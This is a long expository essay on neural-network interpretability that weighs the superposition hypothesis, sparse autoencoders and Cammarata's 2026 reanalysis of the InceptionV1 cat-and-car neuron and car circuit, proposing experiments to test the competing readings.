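Anthropic had a practical reason to study superposition. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that it has no mechanism for certain harmful behaviours. Going through the neurons would produce such a list only in a network without superposition, so Elhage and colleagues considered three ways to get rid of it: training networks that don't have it, finding the overlapping directions after training, or combining the two.

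Anthropic tried the first option and gave it up. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes training models in which very few neurons could be active at once, in the extreme case only one. This eliminates superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A but has to guess among three words otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing overlaps.

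By 2023, the main proponents of superposition had shown that a polysemantic neuron isn't necessarily evidence for it. Later summaries of their work rarely mention this.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second option leaves the network alone and trains another model on its activations. If x is the list of activations in a layer, a sparse autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ is how active that direction is. The sparse autoencoder computes fᵢ much as a neuron would:

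fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

There are usually many more directions than neurons. Training minimizes the error of the approximation plus a penalty:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here x̂ is the approximation. Each active direction adds to the penalty, so the sparse autoencoder learns to approximate each x with only a few of them. A larger λ gives fewer active directions and a worse approximation. In the pentagon network, where most inputs contain at most one feature, a sparse autoencoder with five directions should be able to find all five features.

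The method is older than the theory. Olshausen and Field decomposed natural images into sparse sets of learned patterns in the 1990s, and in 2017 Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Superposition gave researchers a reason to expect that the directions the method found would be the network's real features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a parallel project that built on earlier work by Sharkey and colleagues, explicitly argues that if superposition requires sparse features, looking for sparse combinations of directions should recover them.

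### The median neuron's score of zero

Bricken and colleagues tested the idea on about the simplest language model that has neurons. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention blocks that move information between tokens and MLP blocks that contain the neurons. Their model had one block of each kind and 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixture of text, and then trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activations. The smallest autoencoder had 512 directions and the largest had 131,072. They mostly analyzed one with 4,096.

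Some of the directions were very specific. One responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this direction was active. That share was 98% at the direction's strongest activations and 25% at its weakest. When the team forced the direction to stay active, the model began to produce Arabic text. They also searched the neurons for Arabic script and found only one neuron with any in its top twenty examples, where it appeared in a single example. Someone who studied only the neurons could easily have concluded that the model had learned nothing about Arabic.

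To compare directions and neurons more generally, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 of them without knowing which were which. He rated how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the effects on the model's output. He judged examples from the whole range of activations, which is a stricter test than looking only at the top ones. The median score was 12 for directions, out of a maximum that Cammarata gives as 14, and 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't form even a hypothesis.

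An automated comparison also favored directions over neurons, but by a smaller margin. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read an explanation and then decided which words the neuron or direction made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for directions and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The score of 0 became one of the most striking numbers in the case against neurons, but it deserves some caution. A single rater, who was also an author, scored a small sample. These problems are fairly minor, since a slightly biased rater is unlikely to produce a gap between 0 and 12. The choice of model matters more. Its 512 neurons had to handle everything from legal language to DNA sequences, with no further layers to combine their outputs into something more specific. GPT-2 XL has 600 times as many neurons, spread over 48 layers. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model because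 it took little compute to train and was easy to analyse, and they described it as a testbed. Their experiment doesn't show how readable a neuron is in the middle of a large model.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses these directions, which could be a more convenient description of the same activity. Bricken and colleagues left this open, although they found similar directions in a second model trained from a different random start, which suggests that the directions aren't an accident of one training run. When the sparse autoencoder's approximation replaced the neurons' activations, the model lost 21% of the benefit it got from the MLP block. With the largest sparse autoencoder, it lost 5.5%.

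### Sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

In May 2024, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. For about a year afterward, many people outside the field, and some within it, thought of sparse autoencoders and interpretability research as more or less the same thing. The best argument for the method is that it finds things nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic found over 30 million features in the model, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. Amplifying another feature made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost any conversation.

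But that demonstration didn't compare the method with simpler ones. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from researchers at Stanford, compared them on steering, the task of making a model's output reflect a chosen concept. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and on the basic version of the task, no method that edits a model's internal activations did better than asking for the concept in the prompt. The dispute continued with a reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, which had appeared by mid-2026. Google DeepMind also published discouraging results in 2025, and that December a group led by Neel Nanda argued that the field should put less effort into fully reverse engineering large models and more into practical problems.

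The features also may not reflect what a network has learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and automated explanations of the features scored about as well as they did for trained models. Because a random network has learned nothing, a high score doesn't prove that a feature represents a learned concept.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many directions that responded to a single word but could make little sense of the others. The two results can be reconciled because a direction that responds to one word is easy to explain, so it will score well on an automated test even in a network that computes nothing useful. The random networks therefore give more reason to doubt the scores than to doubt every feature. The Arabic direction, for instance,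 affects the model's output in ways that make sense, even though the sparse autoencoder was not trained on that output.

It is also unclear how many features a network has. A larger sparse autoencoder tends to split one feature into several narrower ones, and one autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The sparsity penalty doesn't determine the right number, because it is the same for one direction with an activation of 1 as for two with activations of 0.5. Comparing autoencoders of different sizes takes a lot of computing power. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, took over a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

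These problems are only weak support for going back to studying neurons, though they are sometimes taken as a reason to. Superposition could be real even if sparse autoencoders are bad at undoing it, and prompting could be the best way to steer a model whatever its neurons look like. The successes of sparse autoencoders are also weak evidence for superposition, because a sparse autoencoder with eight times as many directions as neurons will produce narrower categories than the neurons do, whether the neurons mix unrelated things or just cover broad concepts.

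### How a few examples became background knowledge

The chain of citations is short, and Olah is an author of almost every paper in it. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues cited *Feature Visualization* for the existence of polysemantic neurons and *Zoom In* for the superposition hypothesis, which they called one of the "most plausible seeming explanations". They also wrote that, in their experience, it "seems rare" for a neuron in a large language model to match a clean feature.

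A year later, Bricken and colleagues opened by claiming that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Their first example was the cat-and-car neuron, and their second was a neuron from their one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's short version for a wider audience, used the same two neurons to support a broader claim, that individual neurons "do not have consistent relationships to network behavior". It described the cat-and-car neuron as coming from "a classic vision model" and did not mention that anyone might question what the neuron detects.

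In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought the story to a much larger audience with *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He presents the early work on image models as a success, citing car detectors that look for wheels below the car. In language models, he writes, the team found some clear neurons, but "the vast majority were an incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts, a phenomenon the team called superposition.

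Polysemanticity was the observation that single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and superposition was one proposed cause. Using one name for both is a mistake because it counts every confusing neuron as a confirmed case of superposition and leaves no room to ask whether some have another cause. Elhage and colleagues had kept the terms apart, and Bricken and colleagues had given an example of one without the other.

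Amodei thought interpretability could become something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. His optimism depended on sparse autoencoders and the circuits built from their features, and he described superposition as the obstacle that had "blocked progress for a while".

OpenAI started from the same premise in November 2025 but took the other approach. In announcing its sparse-circuits work, the company wrote as background, without giving evidence, that most neurons in ordinary networks "seem to perform many distinct functions". The researchers trained models much like GPT-2 but forced the great majority of the weights to be zero, leaving each neuron with only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary network. Anthropic's earlier failure didn't rule out this approach, because Anthropic had limited how many neurons could be active, not the connections between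 them.

The team then looked for the smallest part of a model that could still do a simple task. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that detects any quotation mark and another that tells single marks from double ones. Much later in the model, an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

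This is a more complete explanation than anyone had for a circuit in *Zoom In*, and the researchers got it by reading neurons and weights directly. But they could only partly explain more complicated behaviours, their models were far smaller than commercial ones, and setting more weights to zero made a model of a given size less capable. The experiment also doesn't test the premise, because the team measured interpretability by how small a circuit was, and a neuron in an ordinary network could have thousands of connections and still have one clear meaning.

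### Cammarata's share of the responsibility

Cammarata helped supply the early examples but had a much smaller part in the theory that grew out of them. He gave Elhage and colleagues detailed feedback on the toy models, but he didn't co-write that paper or *Towards Monosemanticity*. Olah co-wrote both and did more than anyone else to turn the examples into a theory.

The idea that single units are the wrong thing to study is also much older than either of them. In 1986, Paul Smolensky proposed that neural networks store information as patterns across many units. Neuroscientists had a similar debate, and Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from it. Suppose a network has to represent 16 objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. It could use 16 neurons, one per object; eight neurons, one for each shape and each colour; or four on-off neurons, with a different code for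 each object, since 2⁴ is 16. People have called both the eight-neuron and four-neuron schemes "distributed", but only the four-neuron code makes individual neurons hard to read.

Smolensky's idea led some researchers away from neurons independently of *Zoom In*. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues drew on it for distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in a network by swapping their values between two inputs and observing the effect. Anthropic's researchers had also looked at neurons in their own language models and found most of them confusing. They would probably have moved away from single neurons even if nobody had published the cat-and-car neuron.

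Some researchers kept studying neurons. Cammarata later surveyed neurons in CLIP and GPT-2, and Dreyer and colleagues were still tracing the circuits behind individual neurons in 2024. Both projects assumed that polysemantic neurons exist, however, and the GPT-2 survey became further evidence against studying neurons directly.

Many people already suspected that neurons responded to mixtures of things, but the car circuit, one of the 2020 examples, suggested that the mixing was not accidental. If so, better pictures and longer study would never have made those neurons readable, and training a second model was a reasonable response. Cammarata and Olah's reading of that one circuit therefore mattered more than the number of confusing neurons, but hardly anyone went back to check it until 2026.

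## The two 2020 examples examined again in 2026

Cammarata returned to both examples with better methods for visualizing neurons and with AI agents that could trace connections. He now calls both "errors". In his new reading, neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, and the supposed dog neurons in the car circuit detect objects that face the camera. He describes the checks behind both readings but gives no measurements.

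### Fox faces, flames and jets of water

According to 高, 4e:55 activates for four kinds of image: the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the pointed front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels push its total below zero.

The flames and fireboats matter most here because the 2017 description of the neuron already included foxes and cars, so any new label had to fit them. AISafety.info explains the logic with another possible shared property, sleekness. If the neuron detected sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but the page reports that researchers who tried this kind of experiment found only cats and cars. Flames and water jets test the V shape in the same way that ferrets test sleekness. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether things like flames and water jets activate the neuron, which is easy to check because ImageNet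 has a label for fireboats.

The negative pole also gives some support. The car detector in layer 4c responds to wheels below windows, so if 4e:55 were partly a car neuron, one might expect wheels to excite it. But the 2020 description was "fronts of cars", and a detector for car fronts might use wheels to rule out side views. The negative pole shows what counts as evidence against the neuron's pattern, but ReLU turns every negative total into zero, so the neuron's output to later layers is the same for a ball as for a blank wall.

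Olah and colleagues reported that 4e:55 also responds to cat legs, which 高's newer list doesn't include. Two legs set apart form an upside-down V, while a fox's face and a fireboat's spray form Vs that open upwards. Neurons in InceptionV1 are often sensitive to orientation, so the label should specify which way the V points.

All of this evidence comes from images. 高 mentions no test of the connections into 4e:55, although they should be unusually easy to read. The first 256 neurons of layer 4e come from its 1-by-1 branch, so neuron 55 has a single weight for each of the 528 neurons in 4d instead of a grid of weights. Because it receives input from only one position in 4d, it can't assemble a V from smaller pieces at different positions, the way a curve detector can assemble an arc. If it detects V shapes, neurons in 4d must already detect them, or at least their slanted or pointed parts.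 Sorting the 528 weights would show whether most of the input comes from such neurons or from separate cat and car neurons.

### Objects that face the camera

In the car circuit, a car detector in 4c feeds several neurons in 4d that the 2020 team thought mainly detected dogs. 高 reports that Cammarata's team now thinks these neurons detect an object that directly faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Both a dog looking into the lens and an oncoming car fit this description.

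If this reading is right, it isn't obvious why the car detector should be good evidence that a car is facing the camera. The detector responds to windows above wheels, and wheels are easiest to see from the side. It may also respond to front views, or the 4d neurons may combine it with other evidence of direction.

A direct test would be to rotate three-dimensional models of a car, a dog and an owl in small steps and record the neurons' activations. If the neurons detect pose, their activations should peak when each object faces the camera and fall as it turns to either side. A neuron that detects dogs would instead respond to the dog at many angles and hardly at all to the owl.

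Cammarata's team used gradient tracing and ablation instead. A gradient measures how much an output would change if one activation changed slightly. Suppose z is the network's score for a label such as "sports car", a is the activation of the car detector, and dₖ is the activation of one of the 4d neurons. Leaving out the grid positions, the car detector's contribution through that neuron is roughly

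contribution ≈ a · wₖ · ∂z/∂dₖ

where wₖ is the weight from the car detector to the 4d neuron. This is only an approximation, because a ReLU further up may switch on or off when the change is large. For an ablation, the researcher sets the connection to zero, runs the image again and compares the scores, which gives the exact effect for that image.

The article reports that the car signal passes through the 4d neurons and then divides between the circuit that classifies cars and the circuit that classifies dogs. It doesn't specify how many photographs the team used, which connections they cut or how much the scores changed.

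The signal reaches both circuits, but both explanations predict this. If the 4d neurons detect pose, the car and dog circuits should both use it. If superposition stores a car signal in dog neurons, some of that signal should leak into whatever part of the network uses those neurons to recognize dogs. The deciding question is whether anything later in the network depends on the *combination* of 4d neurons, and Cammarata writes that nothing does.

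Ablations could reveal a later neuron that recovers a feature from several neurons together. Suppose again that a car activates three 4d neurons by 1 each, and that a later neuron recovers the car signal by computing max(0, d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − 2). If the three neurons are instead separate pieces of evidence, a later neuron might compute half their sum.

| 4d neurons removed | Stored car | Separate evidence |
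|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

The stored car disappears when any one neuron is removed, while the separate evidence shrinks in equal steps. Gradients alone wouldn't show this difference, because when all three neurons are active, each has the same gradient in both cases. Real networks will be less tidy, but removing the neurons one at a time and then together is a good way to look for a reader.

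"Nothing reads that combination" is a strong claim because it covers every later neuron, but it is possible to check in InceptionV1. Layer 4d sends its output only to 4e, so any neuron that reads the combination directly must be one of the 832 in 4e.

However, InceptionV1's designers attached an extra classifier to layer 4d during training and removed it afterwards. This classifier had to recognize cars from the neurons in 4d, so training could have led 4d to carry information about cars in a form that nothing in the finished network uses. If so, the extra classifier may have used the combination, and checking this would require examining the discarded classifier.

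Cammarata adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published "a second circuit with the right shape". Such a circuit would need a clean detector, a later layer where the signal is spread over neurons that also have other functions, and a neuron that recovers it. If networks do this all the time, it is surprising that no second example has appeared in six years. This would be stronger evidence against the idea if many people had been looking, but after 2022 most researchers who believed in superposition trained sparse autoencoders instead of tracing connections between neurons.

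### Why the optimized pictures showed cats and dogs

高 compares what went wrong with feature visualization to "reward hacking", in which a program scores well by exploiting a shortcut. The optimizer adds anything that raises the activation, even if it has little to do with the neuron's main function.

Suppose a V shape adds 10 to a neuron's activation and fur adds 3. A metal V scores 10 and a furry V scores 13, so the optimizer will produce the furry V, probably with whiskers and eyes, since those tend to go with fur. A person who looks at the picture will see an animal. The V and the fur both make the neuron fire more, but the picture doesn't show that the V contributes much more than the fur.

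The optimizer can also get stuck, because it only takes small steps that raise the activation. InceptionV1 has so many dog neurons that many routes lead from the starting noise to something doglike. Once the image begins to look like a dog, every small step away from the dog may lower the activation, even if a picture of a car would activate the neuron just as strongly. 高 calls this a "basin" of dog images.

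This explains the dogs in the car circuit well, but it works less well for the cats in 4e:55. ImageNet has about a hundred labels for dogs but only five for domestic cats, and it has more than five for cars. If the optimizer drifted towards common subjects, it should have drifted towards dogs in 4e:55 too. Perhaps it drifted towards fur in general, and a pointed, furry face looks like a cat or a fox. Drift also can't explain why real photographs of cats appeared among the neuron's dataset examples.

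To reduce these problems, Cammarata's team tuned the optimization so that an image had to activate the network much as real photographs do. They also made pictures for the negative pole. Neurons that had seemed chaotic reportedly became clearer with each improvement in the tools, which made Cammarata suspect that the tools had been the problem. His suspicion is reasonable, though a clearer picture isn't necessarily more accurate.

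### How well people can predict a neuron from its pictures

Researchers outside this dispute had already tested feature visualization, and some of their results were available soon after *Zoom In*. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict how neurons in InceptionV1 would respond. Each participant looked at pictures for one neuron, then guessed which of two new photographs activated it more. For some participants, the pictures were optimized images made with the 2017 method. For others, they were ordinary photographs that strongly activated the neuron.

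With the optimized images, people chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, the simple alternative, they were right 92% of the time and were also faster and more confident.

That comparison doesn't quite address the main argument for feature visualization, that it shows what causes a neuron to activate. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann and colleagues asked people which of two patches in a photograph would change a neuron's activation more if covered up. People who had seen no pictures of what the neuron responds to were right 60% of the time. Optimized images raised this to 68%, and photographs to about 67%. The experiment should have been a good place to find any special advantage feature visualization has in showing causes, but optimized images helped people only about one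 percentage point more than photographs did.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a deeper problem in *Don't trust your eyes*. By adding small circuits to a network, they made feature visualization produce pictures of their choosing without changing how the network treated photographs. Nobody suspects that InceptionV1 contains such circuits, but they also found that in ordinary networks, optimized images and photographs of the same subject activated quite different neurons in many of the layers.

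They also proved that feature visualization can reliably describe only a very small class of functions, because the highest point of a function reveals little about the rest of it. In the furry V example, a neuron that scores 10 for a bare V would produce the same picture as one that scores 0 for a bare V and 13 only when the V also has fur.

These studies support Cammarata's complaint about the old evidence, since feature visualization isn't reliable enough to prove that 4e:55 responds to cats and cars for unrelated reasons. But Cammarata's new pictures also come from optimization. Keeping them close to the behaviour of real photographs is a sensible response to what Geirhos and colleagues found in ordinary networks. Their proof still applies, though, so even a realistic image of a V is little evidence of how the neuron responds to everything else. Ordinary photographs of flames and fireboats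 would be better evidence for the V shape.

### Whether "V shape" could turn out to be wrong

A V is easy to find in a photograph, since shirt collars, roofs, beaks, bent elbows and the bows of ships all contain one. Foxes and cars helped to suggest the label, so only flames and fireboats are new evidence. If someone looking for a V can find one in half of all photographs, the chance that those two unrelated kinds of image would both contain one is 1 in 4, compared with 1 in 16 for all four. The round shapes on the negative pole strengthen the case somewhat, though a person who already has a V in mind may also be quick to notice circles.

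Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He was talking about the essay in general, but the V shape is one of the easier parts to turn into a testable prediction. Someone would first have to choose images on which the two readings differ.

| Image | If 4e:55 detects V shapes | If it mixes cats and cars |
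|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat with a pointed face | Strong | Strong |
| Persian cat with a flat, round face | Weak or negative | Strong |
| Car with a rounded front, seen head-on | Weak or negative | Strong |
| Fireboat with crossing jets of water | Strong | Weak |
| Slice of pizza, point downwards | Strong | Weak |

The Persian cat is a particularly good test because it is one of ImageNet's five cat labels, so photographs are easy to get. If Persian cats activate 4e:55 as strongly as Siamese cats do, the V reading is doubtful. If pizza slices, collars and beaks do not activate the neuron, the label is too broad, even if every image that activates it contains a V. Huang and colleagues had checked explanations of GPT-2 neurons for the same weakness.

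The result may well fall between the two columns. One could then have people who don't know the activations label a few thousand photographs, and fit

total ≈ α · V + β · cat + γ · car

where V, cat and car are each 1 if the photograph contains that thing and 0 if it doesn't. If α is large and the other two are close to zero, cats and cars matter only because they contain Vs. If β and γ stay large after allowing for the shape, the neuron responds to cats and cars as such, and the 2020 description was at least partly right. A furry V that scores 13 when a bare one scores 10 would count mostly in favour of Cammarata, but not entirely.

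### Whether a shared shape rules out superposition

If the V reading passes all these tests, 4e:55 is no longer an example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things, but InceptionV1 could still have superposition. The cat-and-car neuron was never enough to establish superposition, so losing it as an example doesn't refute the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues also expected the relationships between features to affect which ones share a neuron, so a sensible grouping is compatible with their theory.

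A V neuron suggests another way for a network to represent many things with few neurons. Suppose a network has ten neurons for outlines and ten for materials. Together they can describe 100 kinds of object. A furry V might be a fox's face, and a metal V the front of a car. Each neuron has a clear meaning, yet responds to ten different kinds of object. This is a simple form of composition, and Cammarata calls what happened in the car circuit "ordinary generalization and composition". *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* also lists compositional representation among the ways a neuron can seem to have several meanings without superposition.

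This arrangement can still be ambiguous. A furry V and a metal ball in the same place activate the neurons for V, round, fur and metal, and so do a metal V and a furry ball. This ambiguity is much like the interference in Elhage and colleagues' toy models, and this arrangement also works best when few things appear together. The practical difference is that a researcher can read the neurons directly.

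Sparse autoencoders don't settle whether a neuron mixes unrelated things. Gorton used them to split some apparently polysemantic neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 into features with narrower meanings. But one could also split a V detector into fox faces and car fronts, and both parts would be easy to label. To show that a neuron mixes unrelated things, one would have to show that its parts have nothing in common that the network uses.

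It may also matter where in a network one looks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained transformers near full capacity probably store extra features in nearly perpendicular directions. She expects to find these features in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, rather than in the neurons. Her main reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and she thinks the residual stream needs the compression more. Another of her reasons relies on VPD, a method for splitting up a model's weights developed by Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, so her view isn't completely independent of the company.

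InceptionV1 has no residual stream, but before the larger convolutions in layer 4e, it compresses the 528 neurons of 4d into 160 channels for one branch and 32 for another. Olah and colleagues' weight diagrams skip over these narrow steps. Neither of the famous examples is about these channels, though they are an obvious place to look if InceptionV1 packs unrelated features together anywhere.

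## Retraining experiments: does a network short of neurons mix unrelated concepts?

To learn what a network does when it runs short of neurons, someone has to retrain it with different numbers of them. Cammarata modernized InceptionV1 without making it bigger, then trained the modern version at many sizes. He also cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10. He reports that the neurons were readable each time, and that when there were fewer of them, they covered broader concepts instead of mixing unrelated ones.

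### The same photographs, a newer architecture

In the main experiment, Cammarata kept InceptionV1's size and training data but changed its architecture. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer. In the modernized version, Cammarata calls 99–100% of that layer's neurons "easily interpretable" and says the rest of the model is broadly legible too.

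He blames the old result on design problems that made the late layers "overflow", and on weak tools that made the mess look worse. The remedies were ordinary changes that engineers had adopted to help deep layers learn, with no thought of making networks easier to read. The best-known change of this kind is the residual connection, which became standard after 2015. It adds a layer's input x to whatever the layer computes from it, F(x):

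y = x + F(x)

Without a residual connection, a layer has to reproduce everything that later layers will need, and copying information it has nothing to add to takes up neurons. A residual connection carries that information forward, which frees those neurons for new work. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so its last layers may have had a lot of copying to do, which is one way they could have run short of neurons.

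Better tools can't account for the whole improvement, because when Cammarata retrains the original architecture today and examines it with the new tools, its deep layers are still messy. The tools do seem to help. He reports that they greatly raised the readable share of the original network, though he gives no figure. It would also be useful to view the modernized network with the 2017 method. If its last layer were readable even then, skeptics could confirm the result without having to trust the new pictures.

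It is unclear what the 99–100% figure means, because the essay's summary doesn't define "easily interpretable" and 高 says only that the neurons have fairly clear explanations. A rater who accepts "pointed things" as an explanation will count more neurons as interpretable than one who wants to predict the activation on a new photograph. Cammarata has put the retrained network online, so other people can at least browse it and dispute the figure.

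The last layer is also a fairly weak test of superposition. In the original network it has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 labels, enough for one neuron per label. The layer may need to represent other things too, such as backgrounds, but a readable last layer wouldn't surprise someone who believes that networks mix concepts only when they run short of neurons. However, the original had the same labels and number of neurons, and its last layer was hard to read. That fits Cammarata's claim that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, but it is little evidence about a network that really is short of neurons.

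### A 300-fold range of sizes

Cammarata trained versions of the modernized network across a 300-fold range in size, and he describes all of them as broadly legible. A small version has one neuron that covers many kinds of car, where a larger version has separate neurons for specific cars.

This is a better test, because the small versions probably do have too few neurons. The number of weights between two layers is proportional to the product of their widths. If size means the number of weights, and Cammarata varied only the widths, then a 300-fold difference in size makes the smallest network's layers about 1/17 as wide as the largest's. If the largest had 1,024 neurons in its last layer, the smallest would have about 60 for the same 1,000 labels.

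With 60 neurons, the network can't give each of the 1,000 labels its own neuron, so it has to identify labels by combinations of neurons. In principle, ten yes-or-no questions can tell 1,000 labels apart, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The questions could be sensible, such as whether the thing is an animal, or arbitrary, such as whether it is a terrier, a teapot or a fire engine. Both kinds separate the labels equally well, but sensible questions should be easier to compute from the layers below, since animals share fur and eyes, and a wrong answer to one is less likely to make the network mistake a dog for a teapot. So it makes sense that a small network would learn broad concepts rather than arbitrary lists.

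One could check this without asking anyone to judge pictures. ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree, with terriers under dogs and dogs under animals. For each neuron in the last layer, a program could measure how far apart the twenty labels it supports most strongly are in the tree, then compare that with the distance between twenty random labels. If neurons in the small networks cover broad concepts, their labels should be much closer together than random ones. The test would undercount readable neurons, because a neuron for V shapes would fail despite having a single meaning, but it would apply the same criterion to every network.

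### Ten neurons in place of 480

In the most extreme experiment, Cammarata reduced layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so all the information about the image that reaches later layers has to pass through those 10 neurons.

高 writes that all ten neurons were readable. One "curve and ring" neuron replaced the ten curve detectors that *Curve Detectors* describes, and two neurons for round things replaced a more complicated set of circle detectors. He doesn't describe the other seven. (He also writes that all 480 of the original neurons detected curves, but only ten of them did.)

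The ten neurons didn't end up with 480 unrelated features jumbled together, but superposition theory doesn't quite predict that they would. Elhage and colleagues' limit on how many features fit into a layer rises as the features get rarer. With natural logarithms and the unknown constant set to 1, ten neurons have room for about 43 features that are each present 10% of the time, or about 217 that are each present 1% of the time. Features in early layers are common, and *Curve Detectors* puts the curve neurons' firing rate at about 10% of positions. So even if the network used superposition, it would probably have dropped most of the 480 features and mixed a few dozen.

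That would still be about four features per neuron, so the result counts against superposition to some extent. The evidence is weaker because curve detectors at neighbouring angles aren't independent, since the same curve activates both. In the toy models, when two features usually occurred together and the network had room for only one, it sometimes stored their combination, which is close to what the "curve and ring" neuron does.

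An image model also loses little information by merging curves of different angles into one neuron, because later layers can recover the angle from where that neuron fires. On the rim of a wheel, for example, the merged neuron in layer 3b fires at several positions that trace the rim, so a later neuron that looks at a patch of the map can detect which way the curve bends. This wouldn't work in layer 5b, where the network averages each neuron over all positions before scoring the labels. Cutting 5b to ten neurons would leave ten numbers to distinguish 1,000 labels, and it would be much more impressive if all ten were readable then.

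The paper also doesn't report how accurately the network classified photographs when it was short of neurons. This matters because a network that no longer represents most of its concepts can easily represent the rest without mixing unrelated ones in the same neuron.

### How "iy" became "do it yourself"

Cammarata accepts that some neurons have several meanings, and he thinks most of them acquired those meanings by recursive generalization. In his example, a neuron in a language model detected "iy" early in training. It then grew to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and after that "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. Cammarata compares the process to a branch that sprouts smaller branches, which can sprout their own.

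There is a simple reason to expect something like this from neurons with a ReLU. During training, the change to the weight on input xᵢ is

Δwᵢ = −η · (∂L/∂a) · xᵢ if the neuron's total is positive, and 0 if it is not

where L is the network's error, a is the neuron's activation and η is a small step size. A neuron that doesn't fire on an example learns nothing from it. So if it is going to pick up something new, it has to start from examples on which it already fires.

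Suppose a neuron has one input for the letters "iy", with a weight of 1, and one for talk of home repairs, with a weight of 0. Its constant is −0.5. The phrase "do it yourself" activates only the repairs input, so the total is −0.5 and the neuron neither fires nor learns. But "diy" activates both inputs. If firing there helps the model, each such example might raise both weights by 0.1. After six examples, the weight on repairs is 0.6, which brings the total for "do it yourself" above zero. The neuron now fires on that phrase and can learn from it too.

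This is a sketch, and in practice the constant would change too. Many modern language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so their neurons can learn a little even when nearly off. At the start of training, a neuron with random weights may already fire on unrelated things, and the same rule could then preserve that arbitrary pairing.

高 illustrates the idea for images with a neuron that at first recognizes only canola flowers. It comes to respond to other yellow things and to round ones, then to dogs standing in canola fields, and finally to broccoli. Each step seems reasonable, but there is cause to be a little suspicious. If every concept has twenty plausible neighbours, four steps can reach up to 160,000 concepts, so a person who is free to choose the steps afterwards can connect almost anything with anything.

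The order of events during training is better evidence than a plausible story. If "diy" was the bridge, the neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", which can be checked in copies of the model saved at different stages of training. One could also train a model on text with every "diy" deleted. Neurons that detect "iy" should then rarely end up responding to "do it yourself".

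Cammarata also applied the idea to the least legible neurons he could find. He retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, followed these neurons through training, and found them "overgrowing locally into reasonable, adjacent territory". Starting with the worst neurons was a good choice because nobody can accuse him of picking the easy ones, but he still decided what counted as adjacent.

### Mixing without a shortage

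Networks can also mix unrelated features when they have more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a mathematical analysis and small experiments. The weights are random before training, so one neuron may by chance respond to two features slightly more than other neurons do. Training can then strengthen both responses instead of moving one of them to a free neuron.

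As a rough estimate, if n features each settle on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/2m. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs, even though nine tenths of the neurons are free. Bricken and colleagues had found that mixing can also happen because a neuron with two meanings gives a lower training loss than a neuron with one.

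So finding unrelated concepts mixed together in a real network wouldn't prove that the network was short of neurons. But the three explanations make partly different predictions.

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization | Chance at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shares a neuron | Things that rarely occur together | Things linked by a chain of similar or associated things | Any pair |
| Order in training | No bridge needed | The bridge comes first | Both present from early on |
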